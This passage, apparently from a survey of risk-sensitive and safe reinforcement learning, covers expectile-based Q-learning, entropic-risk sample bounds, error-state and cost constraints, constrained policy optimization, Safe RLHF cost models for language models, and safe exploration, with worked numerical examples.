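The parameter κ lies between −1 and 1. When κ is 0, the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning. When κ is above 0, an outcome that is worse than expected changes the value estimate more than one that is better than expected by the same amount. Neuneier and Mihatsch compare this to the way a pessimistic person learns. The designer doesn't have to change the rewards or add past rewards to the state.

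For the lottery ticket, the estimate $v$ stops drifting when the weighted errors balance:

$$(1-\kappa)\times 0.05\,(1000 - v) = (1+\kappa)\times 0.95\,v \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{50(1-\kappa)}{1+0.9\kappa}$$

The ticket is worth 50 at κ = 0, 17.2 at κ = 0.5 and 2.8 at κ = 0.9. A risk-seeking learner with κ = −0.5 values it at 136. A sure payment of 50 is worth 50 at every κ, because once the learner has learned to expect 50, the outcome is never better or worse than expected.

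Before then, errors in the learner's estimates also count as surprises. At κ = 0.9, the learner corrects an overestimate 19 times as fast as an underestimate of the same size. If all the estimates start too low, the learner may therefore take a long time to discover that a safe action is good.

### The learned value is an expectile

Statisticians call the balance point $v$ an expectile, a term that Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced in 1987. The mean balances the distances to outcomes above and below it, and an expectile balances them after weighting the two sides differently. In the usual notation, κ corresponds to the expectile at level (1 − κ)/2, so κ = 0.5 gives the 25% expectile.

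An expectile also minimizes the average squared error when overestimates and underestimates have different weights. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) calls a measure "elicitable" if one can find it by minimizing a loss over samples in this way. Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule works with one sample at a time because each correction is a small step towards the minimum.

Rearranging the balance condition for a gamble $X$ gives

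$$v = \mathbb{E}[X] - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\,|X - v|$$

The value is the mean minus κ times the average distance of the outcomes from the value itself. García and Fernández's survey lists the method under weighted sums of return and risk, and this formula gives some support for this. Unlike θ, κ has no unit, so if every payment doubles, the deduction for risk also doubles.

For κ above 0, an expectile is also a worst case. It is the lowest average that can result from reweighting the outcomes without raising any outcome's weight relative to another's by more than a factor of (1 + κ)/(1 − κ). At κ = 0.5 the factor is 3, and the worst reweighting cuts the chance of winning the lottery from 0.05 to 0.0172, which gives 17.2 again. Because the expectile is the lowest of a set of averages, it satisfies all four requirements for a coherent measure, as CVaR does.

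The pump shows the same effect over many steps. With the original rewards and γ = 0.8, an operator with κ = 0.5 values hard running at 15.7, which would be the expected return if the pump broke half the time. Weighting breakdown by 1.5 and survival by 0.5 turns the odds of a breakdown from one to three into even odds. An operator switches to gentle running once κ reaches about 0.19, which corresponds to a breakdown probability of 0.33, the same upper limit at which the robust operator switched.

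### Convergence and the limits of κ

Neuneier and Mihatsch state that value iteration with the new weights reduces the largest error by at least a factor of

$$1 - \alpha(1-|\kappa|)(1-\gamma)$$

in each sweep. It follows that the values have a unique solution for every κ strictly between −1 and 1. Their Q-learning rule converges to it with probability one if the values are in a table and the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes hold. They claim the same for linear function approximation only in problems where the agent just has to decide when to stop.

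Convergence slows as κ approaches either limit. With γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the factor is 0.9 at κ = 0, so seven sweeps are enough to halve the error. At κ = 0.9 the factor is 0.99, and guaranteeing that the error halves takes 69 sweeps.

As κ approaches 1, the policy's worst return approaches the optimum under Heger's criterion, and it does so faster when the worst transitions are more likely. At κ = 1, the learner ignores good surprises, so every value of 0 or below satisfies the balance condition for the lottery ticket, and a learner that starts at −100 stays there. Near κ = −1, the best outcome mostly determines the learner's value for the ticket, which approaches 1,000.

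### An artificial stock market

In the 1998 experiment, an investor repeatedly chooses between a share and cash. The share price lies between 1 and 2 and tends to rise, but the higher it is, the more likely it is to crash. Cash earns nothing, while the share earns its relative price change. Moving from cash into the share has a fixed and a variable cost. The learner receives the price and its current holding as input, stores its value estimates in a table, and trains on 2,000 simulated data points.

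As κ rose, the investor bought the share in fewer situations:

| κ | Change in the learned policy |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | More cautious, but only when holding cash |
| 0.5 | Still more cautious |
| 0.8 | Also more cautious when already holding the share |
| 0.9 | Invests in the share in only five cases |
| 1 | Never invests, because the price can always fall |

Neuneier and Mihatsch then compared 10,000 runs of each policy (κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4) from a starting state in which a crash was likely. The investor had fewer losses with higher κ, while the distribution of gains hardly changed. They contrast this effect with that of a penalty on variance.

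However, the market suits the method because crashes depend on a price that the learner can see, so the learner can avoid many of them by staying out when the price is high. The paper gives no average returns for the three policies, so it doesn't show how much expected profit the investor gave up.

### Keeping track of the true average

The weighted values no longer equal the learner's average earnings. At κ = 0.1, the pump operator still chooses hard running, but values it at 27.4 instead of 30. Anyone who used these values to forecast income or decide whether to buy another pump would underestimate the profit.

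The learner can solve this by keeping a second table. The first uses κ to choose actions, and the second applies ordinary temporal-difference learning to the rewards from those actions. Both can use the same observations, so the second table requires only extra memory and computation. For the operator with κ = 0.1, the second table converges to 30. It doesn't measure rare losses, so a designer who wants the CVaR of the total has to estimate that separately.

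### Other ways to weigh a surprise

The two weights in Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule are a special case of a broader method. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes* (Shen, Stannat and Obermayer, 2011) replaces the expectation at each step with a "risk map". A risk map must meet the monotonicity and translation requirements for coherent risk measures and assign zero to an outcome of zero. It need not be risk-averse, since people may be cautious in some states and seek risk in others. The paper proves that, under further conditions, dynamic programming still finds the best policy.

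A 2014 paper by Shen and colleagues, also called *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, turns this approach into a form of Q-learning that applies a utility function $u$ to the temporal-difference error. If the balance point is zero, the estimate $v$ settles where $\mathbb{E}[u(x-v)] = 0$, where $x$ is the reward plus the discounted new prediction. A utility function with different shapes for gains and losses can reproduce patterns from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles.

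The same method can recover the exponential criterion. If $u(\delta) = (1 - e^{-\theta\delta})/\theta$, the average correction is zero when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta(x-v)}\big] = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta x}\big]$$

A learner can therefore estimate a certain equivalent from single samples. For the lottery ticket at θ = 0.001, the balance point is 32.1. The remaining practical difficulty is the size of the corrections. At θ = 1, an error of −12 produces a correction of about −163,000 before multiplication by the step size.

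Delétang and colleagues avoid such jumps by multiplying each error by $2/(1+e^{\theta\delta})$, which lies between 0 and 2. They prove that the estimate settles at the exact certain equivalent if the target is normally distributed. For the lopsided lottery ticket, it would settle at 27.7 instead of 32.1.

### How much data a cautious learner needs

A proof of convergence doesn't show how long learning will take. In *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, Mortensen and Talebi (2025) give what they believe are the first upper and lower bounds on the data needed in discounted MDPs when the exponential criterion is applied at every step to the value of the next state. Their algorithm draws the same number of samples from a simulator for every state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and runs value iteration on the estimated model.

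With $S$ states, $A$ actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and a permitted error of ε, they prove that the number of samples must in the worst case grow at least like

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2\theta^2}\,e^{\theta/(1-\gamma)}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. Risk-neutral learning needs about $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$, with no exponential. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the risk-neutral formula gives a million samples per state-action pair. The lower bound gives 2.2 million at θ = 0.1 and 12 billion at θ = 0.2. The missing constants make these figures unreliable as forecasts, but the rapid growth with θ is real.

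The reason is that the criterion is sensitive to events that the learner will almost never see. Suppose an action usually leads to a state worth 100 but has a 1 in 22,000 chance of leading to one worth 0. This chance lowers the average by less than 0.005, but at θ = 0.1 it lowers the certain equivalent by 6.9. The learner needs tens of thousands of samples of that one action to find out whether the danger exists.

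Mortensen and Talebi's upper bound contained the square of the exponential factor, so their algorithm might have needed far more data than the lower bound requires. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) removed the square by analysing the same algorithm more closely. At γ = 0.99 and θ = 0.2, this lowers the upper bound by a factor of nearly half a billion. The remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds grows only as a power of 1/(1 − γ).

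Both papers assume a simulator that can produce a transition from any state on request. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies learning from a fixed set of data, which may contain few examples of some actions. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) covers a wider family of criteria that includes CVaR.

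These bounds for the exponential criterion don't carry over to Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule, which limits how much extra weight a rare event can receive. At κ = 0.5, the 1-in-22,000 danger lowers the value by only about 0.014, three times its effect on the average. A learner that misses the danger therefore makes only a small error under this rule, but the rule also gives the learner little incentive to avoid the danger after detecting it.

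## Safety as avoiding error states and keeping costs under a limit

Every criterion so far is based on a policy's return, so an agent avoids a danger only if the danger lowers its reward. In a chemical plant, where the return is the yield, the designer would have to express an explosion as a loss of yield. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, consider this inappropriate when an explosion could kill people. They designate some states as error states, which end the run, and define risk as the probability of reaching one. Geibel had proposed this definition in 2001.

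The agent then looks for the highest expected return among policies that keep this probability, ρ, at or below a limit ω that the user chooses:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho^\pi(s) \le \omega \ \text{ for every starting state } s$$

### Learning return and risk separately

Suppose that reaching an error state has a cost of 1 and everything else costs nothing. The total cost of a run is then 0 or 1, and its average is the probability of an error. The agent can therefore learn risk in the same way as value, with a second table $R(s,a)$ alongside $Q(s,a)$:

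$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\big]$$
$$R(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \alpha\big[c + R(s',a^*) - R(s,a)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the cost and $a^*$ is the action with the highest value of $\xi Q - R$ in the next state. The weight ξ starts at zero, so the agent first learns to minimize risk, which shows whether it can meet the limit. The algorithm then raises ξ in small steps, and the agent relearns its policy after each one. It stops when the risk in some starting state would exceed ω.

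Geibel and Wysotzki call the method a heuristic. The estimates may oscillate if the return is discounted but the risk is not. Discounting both at the same rate prevents this but understates the risk. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an error after 20 steps would count as 0.12 of an error.

### A grid with dangerous edges

The algorithm was tested on a six-by-six grid. The eleven squares along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal is at (2,2), right beside them, and the other is in the far corner at (6,6). The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. Rewards are discounted with γ = 0.9, so it prefers to reach a goal quickly. Each move has a 21% chance of going in an unintended direction, 7% for each of the three.

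An agent at (5,2) that heads straight for the near goal takes three steps along the row next to the error states. Each step has a 7% chance of ending in an error state, so the agent's risk is about 0.2.

Geibel and Wysotzki set the limit on risk at 0.13. The policy with the highest expected return had an average return of 0.46 over the starting squares, but its risk exceeded the limit at (5,2) and (2,5). The policy with the lowest risk met the limit everywhere and had an average return of 0.442. From (3,3), for example, it sent the agent to the more distant goal. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that also met the limit everywhere.

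Heger's worst-case criterion can't distinguish the safe policy from the others here. Under any policy, a series of slips can move the agent into an error state, so every policy has a worst return of 0.

Variance doesn't measure the danger either. If a policy ends in an error state with probability $q$ and otherwise earns about $g$, the variance of its return is about $g^2q(1-q)$, which is the same for $q = 0.1$ and $q = 0.9$. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals as fast as possible. An agent whose objective also includes average return still has some incentive to avoid error states in this grid, because a run that ends in one earns nothing, but their second experiment removes this incentive.

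### A tank that must not overflow

A tank feeds a distillation column, which works best when the tank's outflow is 0.8. The reward at each of 16 steps is minus the squared difference between the outflow and 0.8. The inflow is random, heavy at first and light later. The tank starts at a level of 0.4 and enters an error state if the level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75.

A controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 has a return of 0 in every run. No policy can have a better average or worst case, and the variance is zero, so every criterion based on the return selects this controller. But at the average inflow, the level reaches 0.74 after four steps, and random variation takes it above 0.75 in about 30% of runs. Geibel and Wysotzki also tried Neuneier and Mihatsch's learning rule, which gives extra weight to outcomes that are worse than expected, and found that changing its parameter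 κ made no difference.

They compared their algorithm with an analytical method that Pu Li and colleagues published in 2002. That method sets a fixed schedule of outflows in advance. The table gives the total squared deviation from 0.8, where lower is better.

| Controller | Risk limit 0.2 | Risk limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, 2002 method | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Fixed schedule, learned | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
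| Learned, responds to the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The controller in the last row observes the level, and this extra information explains at least part of its large improvement. Neither of the two fixed-schedule methods is better at both limits. The learned methods have the advantage of not needing a model of the tank or normally distributed inflows. In a harder version, where the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within limits, the lowest risk the algorithm achieved was 0.062.

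### Constrained Markov decision processes

The same approach works for any cost that the designer wants to keep separate from reward. A constrained MDP adds a cost $c_t$ at each step and a limit $d$ on its expected total:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

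Papers on reinforcement learning usually cite Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) for the problem of keeping costs under a limit, but the problem is much older. In 1963, Cyrus Derman studied when to replace deteriorating equipment if the probability of failure must stay below a bound. His 1970 textbook on Markov decision processes has a chapter on problems with constraints. In 1985, Frederick Beutler and Keith Ross used Lagrange multipliers to analyse the case of a single constraint.

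When the model is finite and known, linear programming solves the problem exactly. Its variables are visit frequencies, the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes each action in each state. For the pump with its original rewards and γ = 0.8, let $h$ be the frequency of hard running, $g$ that of gentle running and $b$ that of repairs. If the pump starts in working order, the frequencies have to satisfy

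$$h + g = 1 + 0.8\,(\tfrac34 h + g + b), \qquad b = 0.8 \times \tfrac14 h$$

The left side of each equation counts visits to a state, and the right side counts the ways of reaching it. The expected return is $10h + 5g - 14b$. If each repair has a cost of 1, the expected cost is $b$. Hard running gives an expected 0.83 repairs and an expected return of 30, while gentle running gives no repairs and a return of 25.

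Suppose the limit is 0.5 repairs. The best solution is $h = 2.5$, $g = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, with a return of 28. Since $h/(h+g) = 5/9$, the operator runs a working pump hard with probability 5/9 at each step. If the operator had to make the same choice every time, only gentle running would meet the limit.

With a single constraint and equal discount factors, there is always an optimal policy that randomizes in at most one state. Geibel and Wysotzki credit this result to Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz. Their own algorithm considers only policies that don't randomize, partly because agents that follow them are more predictable. In the pump example, the most it could achieve is 25.

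The Lagrange method instead gives cost a price λ and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] - d\Big)$$

A learning algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current λ, the weight on cost, and adjusting λ, raising it when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. (Geibel and Wysotzki's ξ corresponds to 1/λ.) For the pump, the right λ is 6. Hard running is always better when λ is below 6, and gentle running is always better when it is above. At 6 the two are equally good, and only the limit determines how often to choose each. λ also measures how much a looser limit would raise the return. Allowing 0.6 repairs instead of 0.5 raises it by 6 × 0.1 = 0.6.

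In practice, the policy can keep alternating between being too cautious and not cautious enough as the penalty on costs changes. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) cites this instability as a reason to look for other methods.

### Four formal requirements

A limit on expected cost is only one way to define safety. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations. The most important distinctions are between the following requirements, where $U$ is a set of unsafe states and $N$ is the number of steps from 0 to $T$ that the agent spends in $U$.

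| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Limited expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[N] \le d$ |
| Limited probability of any violation | $P(N \ge 1) \le \omega$ |
| No violation at any step | $P(s_t \in U) = 0$ for every $t$ |
| Safety that can continue | $P(s_t \in K) = 1$ for every $t$ |

In the last row, $K$ contains the states from which some policy can stay out of $U$ forever with probability 1.

**Expected cost and probability.** A limit on expected cost implies the same limit on the probability of any violation. The number of steps in error states, $N$, is at least 1 whenever there is a violation, so $P(N \ge 1)$ can't exceed $\mathbb{E}[N]$. But a limit on the probability doesn't imply the same limit on expected cost. For example, if a robot falls into a ditch in 1% of runs and stays there for 100 steps, its probability of a violation is 0.01 but its expected cost is 1. A designer who enforces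 the 1% limit by setting the cost limit $d$ to 0.01 would allow the robot to fall in only once in 10,000 runs. When every error ends the run, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's definition, $N$ is never more than 1 and the two requirements are equivalent.

Discounting weakens the implication. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact bound on the effect. Suppose a run has 500 steps, the designer wants a violation in at most 1% of runs, and the budget of 0.01 is spread evenly over the steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the discounted budget is 0.0020, and a violation on the last step counts as 0.0066. A policy could therefore violate the constraint on the last step of 30% of its runs and still meet the limit. The paper shows how to prevent this by tightening the budget, which makes the policy more cautious.

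A policy that never causes a violation has zero expected cost and zero probability of a violation, so it meets any limit on either. Setting either limit to zero rules out violations, while a positive limit allows some risk of them. Sometimes no policy can rule them out. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, for example, an agent on any non-goal square could slip repeatedly towards an edge, so the designer has to accept some risk.

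Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a wall 40 metres away, and its brakes can reduce its speed by 8 metres per second every second. It needs about 56 metres to stop. The car is outside $U$ because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is also outside $K$ because it can't stop in time. If the run ended now, it would contain no violation, so the third requirement doesn't imply the fourth for runs of limited length. If the run never ends, the two requirements are equivalent, because a policy that never commits a violation must keep the car in states from which it can avoid violations forever.

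Starting in $K$ doesn't guarantee safety either. A car 100 metres from the wall can stop in time, but it will still crash if its policy doesn't brake. Hao and colleagues therefore define a set for each policy, containing the states from which that policy stays safe forever. An agent that starts in this set and follows the policy never leaves the set, a property called forward invariance.

They argue that expected cost gives an agent little warning that it is about to leave the set, especially once violations become rare. Their alternative generalizes $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^M]$, where $M$ is the number of steps until the first violation. At γ = 0.9, a violation ten steps away gives a value of 0.35, so the value rises before the violation occurs. For deterministic systems and policies, they prove that their measure is zero exactly when the policy stays safe forever. However, a violation 100 steps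 away gives only 0.00003, which would be hard for a neural network to distinguish from zero.

The same distinction matters when a designer uses a fixed rule to block unsafe actions. In *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an external rule defines which actions are permissible in each state, and the system replaces any other action with the nearest permissible one. If the rule only checks whether the next step hits the wall, the car can accelerate until no permissible action remains. The rule has to keep the car inside $K$, so the designer has to know the boundary of $K$.

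**Total limits and step limits.** Wachi and colleagues claim that a limit on expected total cost can be rewritten as a limit on the expected cost at each step. Their proof sets each step's limit to the average remaining budget, which depends on the policy. The claim is false if the limits are fixed in advance. Suppose the expected total over two steps must not exceed 1. One policy costs 1 on the first step and 0 on the second, and another costs 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Step limits that allow both policies must be at least 1 each, but these also allow a policy that costs 1 on both steps, for a total of 2.

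The conversion does work when the total cost must stay within budget in every run and the agent keeps the remaining budget as part of the state. The agent then only has to check that the next cost fits within the remaining budget. Bäuerle and Ott's method for CVaR similarly adds the remaining target to the state.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Linear programming needs a list of states and their transition probabilities, which isn't available for a robot controlled by a neural network. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) introduced a policy gradient method for such problems. It is designed to keep every policy's cost close to the limit during training, whereas earlier Lagrange methods guaranteed only that the final policy would meet the limit.

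From the current policy $\pi_k$, with expected total cost $J_C(\pi_k)$, the algorithm chooses the next policy by solving

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[A(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_C(s,a)]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \Delta$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the extra return from taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi_k$, compared with following $\pi_k$ throughout. $A_C$ is the same comparison for cost. The algorithm estimates both averages from the states that $\pi_k$ visits. These estimates are reliable only when the new policy behaves much like $\pi_k$, so the last condition limits the average KL divergence between their action distributions.

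Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost exceeds the limit by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\Delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state. At γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, this is 1,400ε. If the cost per step is between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost can't be more than 100, so the bound is useless unless ε is below about 0.07. They also derive an update that provably never exceeds the limit, but its steps are too small to be practical.

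Later methods update the policy differently. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) improves the reward, then projects the policy back within the limit. Mestres and colleagues choose the update closest to the reward gradient among those that satisfy a safety condition. They ran the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their guarantee covers limits on both expected cost and the probability of a violation, but they acknowledge that their experiments don't meet all its assumptions.

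### Cost limits in language-model training

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, even though a detailed answer to a dangerous question may be both very helpful and very harmful.

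*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Josef Dai and colleagues, uses a separate cost model for harm. Annotators say which of two responses is more harmful and whether each is safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss function for training the cost model. If response $y_1$ is the more harmful one, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\big(c(y_1)-c(y_2)\big) - \ln\sigma\big(s_1c(y_1)\big) - \ln\sigma\big(s_2c(y_2)\big)$$

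Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful response above that of the other, and the remaining terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes language-model training as a constrained MDP. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward and the cost both come with the last token. Training maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold, and an additional term stops the model from moving too far from the original. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, the weight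 on the cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), the version for images and text, updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive.

*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that training the language model Alpaca-7B this way lowered the costs of its responses to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. This is limited evidence of greater safety because a learned cost model, not a person, scored the responses.

Safe RLHF's limit on average cost also permits more harm than it appears to, because costs can be negative and very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If 90 responses score −2 and 10 score +10, the average is −0.8, so the language model meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is unsafe. A violation count, by contrast, is never negative, so a limit on its average also limits the probability of a violation.

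Other researchers have proposed stricter or simpler versions:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds a high-confidence guarantee.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of the changing price.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while it generates a response. It also describes a 2026 method called RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

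A constraint on the distribution addresses offsetting most directly, because it can limit the share of harmful responses. A high-confidence guarantee about the average doesn't limit that share, even if one can be very confident that the average is −0.8.

### Who chooses the cost and the limit

In most of this work, the designer chooses both the costs and the limit. The mathematics can show what a choice implies, for example that allowing one more pump repair increases the return by 6, but not how many repairs are acceptable. In Safe RLHF, annotators' judgements of harm determine the cost model, but the developer still sets the limit.

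Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that many real requirements are too complex or subjective to write down. For instance, passengers in a self-driving car differ on which manoeuvres are uncomfortable. Earlier methods infer constraints from expert demonstrations, which can be expensive to collect. Li and colleagues instead ask people to compare pairs of runs and label each run safe or unsafe, then learn both the cost and the threshold from the answers.

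Li and colleagues use the same kind of loss as Safe RLHF, but point out that comparisons show only which run is worse, not by how much. Suppose the limit on average cost is 5, nine runs cost 0, and the tenth costs 100. The average is 10, so the policy violates the limit. A learned cost model might give the nine runs a score of −1 and the tenth a score of 3, with zero as the threshold. It ranks and labels every run correctly, but its average is −0.6, so the policy appears safe. Li and colleagues expect such errors to be common because one accident often leads to others, so a few runs have far higher costs than the rest.

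To fix this, they train the model to score unsafe runs above a margin instead of just above zero. During later training, the algorithm adjusts the margin so that the share of runs the model predicts to be unsafe matches the share that people label unsafe. On a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 20, the resulting policy had a true cost of 18.5, compared with 27.0 with the standard loss.

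But matching the share of unsafe runs doesn't show how high their costs are, so the learned average cost can still be wrong. Too large a margin also made the agent overcautious. Li and colleagues assume that people answer without errors or inconsistencies, which is unlikely if the requirements are as subjective as they say.

The labels would fit more naturally with a limit on the probability of an unsafe run. A designer can estimate that probability by counting labels, without knowing how bad each run was. But a single safe-or-unsafe label per run is harder to learn from. When Mestres and colleagues trained robots with a constraint based on such a label, learning tended to stall, so they used costs recorded at each step and summed over the run instead.

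## Safety as avoiding damage while learning

Geibel and Wysotzki's agent has to make errors to learn how likely they are. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) adapted the method to a simulated helicopter and started the agent with a policy that never crashed. The agent still crashed often for about 3,000 episodes, until it had learned which actions were risky. In a business simulation, it went bankrupt too rarely to learn the risk.

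A crash in simulation wastes only computing time, but a safe final policy is of little use if learning it destroys a real helicopter. Researchers who study safe exploration therefore look for ways to try unfamiliar actions while avoiding serious damage during learning.

The main difficulty is that an agent with no outside knowledge has to visit a dangerous state to find out that it is dangerous. Suppose a robot has two unlabelled switches, one that starts its charger and one that burns out its motor. If the robot presses neither, it learns nothing. Before its first press, it observes the same thing whichever switch is dangerous, so any rule for choosing a switch damages the robot in one of the two cases. Prior knowledge, such as a wiring diagram, can prevent this, but a better learning algorithm can't. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call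 safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed" for this reason.

### Three definitions of a dangerous step

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wanted to run industrial plants without damaging them. They call a transition fatal if its reward is below a threshold τ. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee that the agent will avoid a fatal transition, as when a car is too close to a wall to brake in time. A state is critical if the agent can still avoid a fatal transition, but at least one action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state.

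Their test problem is a simplified gas turbine. The controller can raise or lower the fuel $f$ by 0.05 or leave it unchanged. Each step roughly multiplies the turbine's humming by $2f$, and heavy humming causes damage. The reward rises with fuel and falls with humming, and τ is −1. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming level of 1, the reward is 3.2, but it falls below −1 after six steps even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step. If the humming were at 0.7, immediate cuts would still prevent this.

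To avoid such states, the agent uses a backup policy that leads back to familiar, safe states. The designer can supply an existing controller or have the agent learn one from recorded data with a changed Bellman equation:

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\Big\{ r(s,a,s'),\ \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a') \Big\}$$

Unlike Heger's criterion, which uses the worst total reward, this equation uses the lowest single reward. Before trying an action, the agent estimates the lowest reward that would follow if it took the action once and then switched to the backup policy. It explores outwards from the starting state, trying all the actions it considers safe at one level before moving to the next.

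Hans and colleagues tested a backup policy written by hand and one learned from 324 recorded transitions, and exploration was safe with both. The learned policy was less safe than it could have been because it had so few transitions to learn from. As a result, the agent ruled out actions unnecessarily early and explored a smaller area. In both cases, the data were enough to learn a policy with the optimal average reward of 1.166. However, the method requires the reward to reflect the danger. In Geibel and Wysotzki's tank, where the reward depends only on the outflow, the designer would have to add a penalty for overflowing.

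García and Fernández define risk without using the reward. The agent stores states it has experienced, and a new state $s$ is risky if it is further than a threshold θ from all of them:

$$\text{risk}(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s, s_j) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of state variables, and θ has nothing to do with the risk-aversion coefficient.

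For Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, the danger is getting stuck. Many exploration methods come with guarantees that assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. A crashed helicopter can't fly home, so the assumption fails. Moldovan and Abbeel imagine that somebody recalls the agent at a random time $T$. An outbound policy $\pi_o$ is safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

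$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_o,P}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_r,P}\big(\text{reach home from } s_T\big)\Big] \ge p_{\min}$$

The first expectation is over the transition models $P$ that the agent considers possible, and the user chooses the safety level $p_{\min}$.

This definition judges whole policies instead of single moves because small risks accumulate over repeated moves. If a move has a 2% chance of stranding the agent, the agent has a 90% chance of getting home after five such moves, but only a 36% chance after fifty. The agent also can't replace its uncertainty with an average model. Suppose the only door home is either locked or unlocked, with equal probability. In the average model, each push opens the door with probability 1/2, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get home eventually, although its real chance is only 1/2.

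Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they use a stricter condition that is efficient to check. This condition uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. If a move either always works or never works, and the agent thinks it works with probability $p$, the penalty is $2p(1-p)$. The agent first finds the best return policy, then solves a constrained MDP to find the best exploration policy that meets the safety level. The penalty makes the method conservative, and in one of their examples it overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

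They tested the method on a terrain map of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell in 15,000 steps.

| Safety level | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Without a safety condition, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than it did under even the most cautious setting. A condition based on the average model alone, without the penalties, did no better than having no condition. Among the cautious settings, the rover gathered more information when it was allowed to take more risk. Lowering the safety level from 0.98 to 0.70 increased the information almost fivefold, but someone with only one rover would probably not accept a 30% chance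 of losing it.

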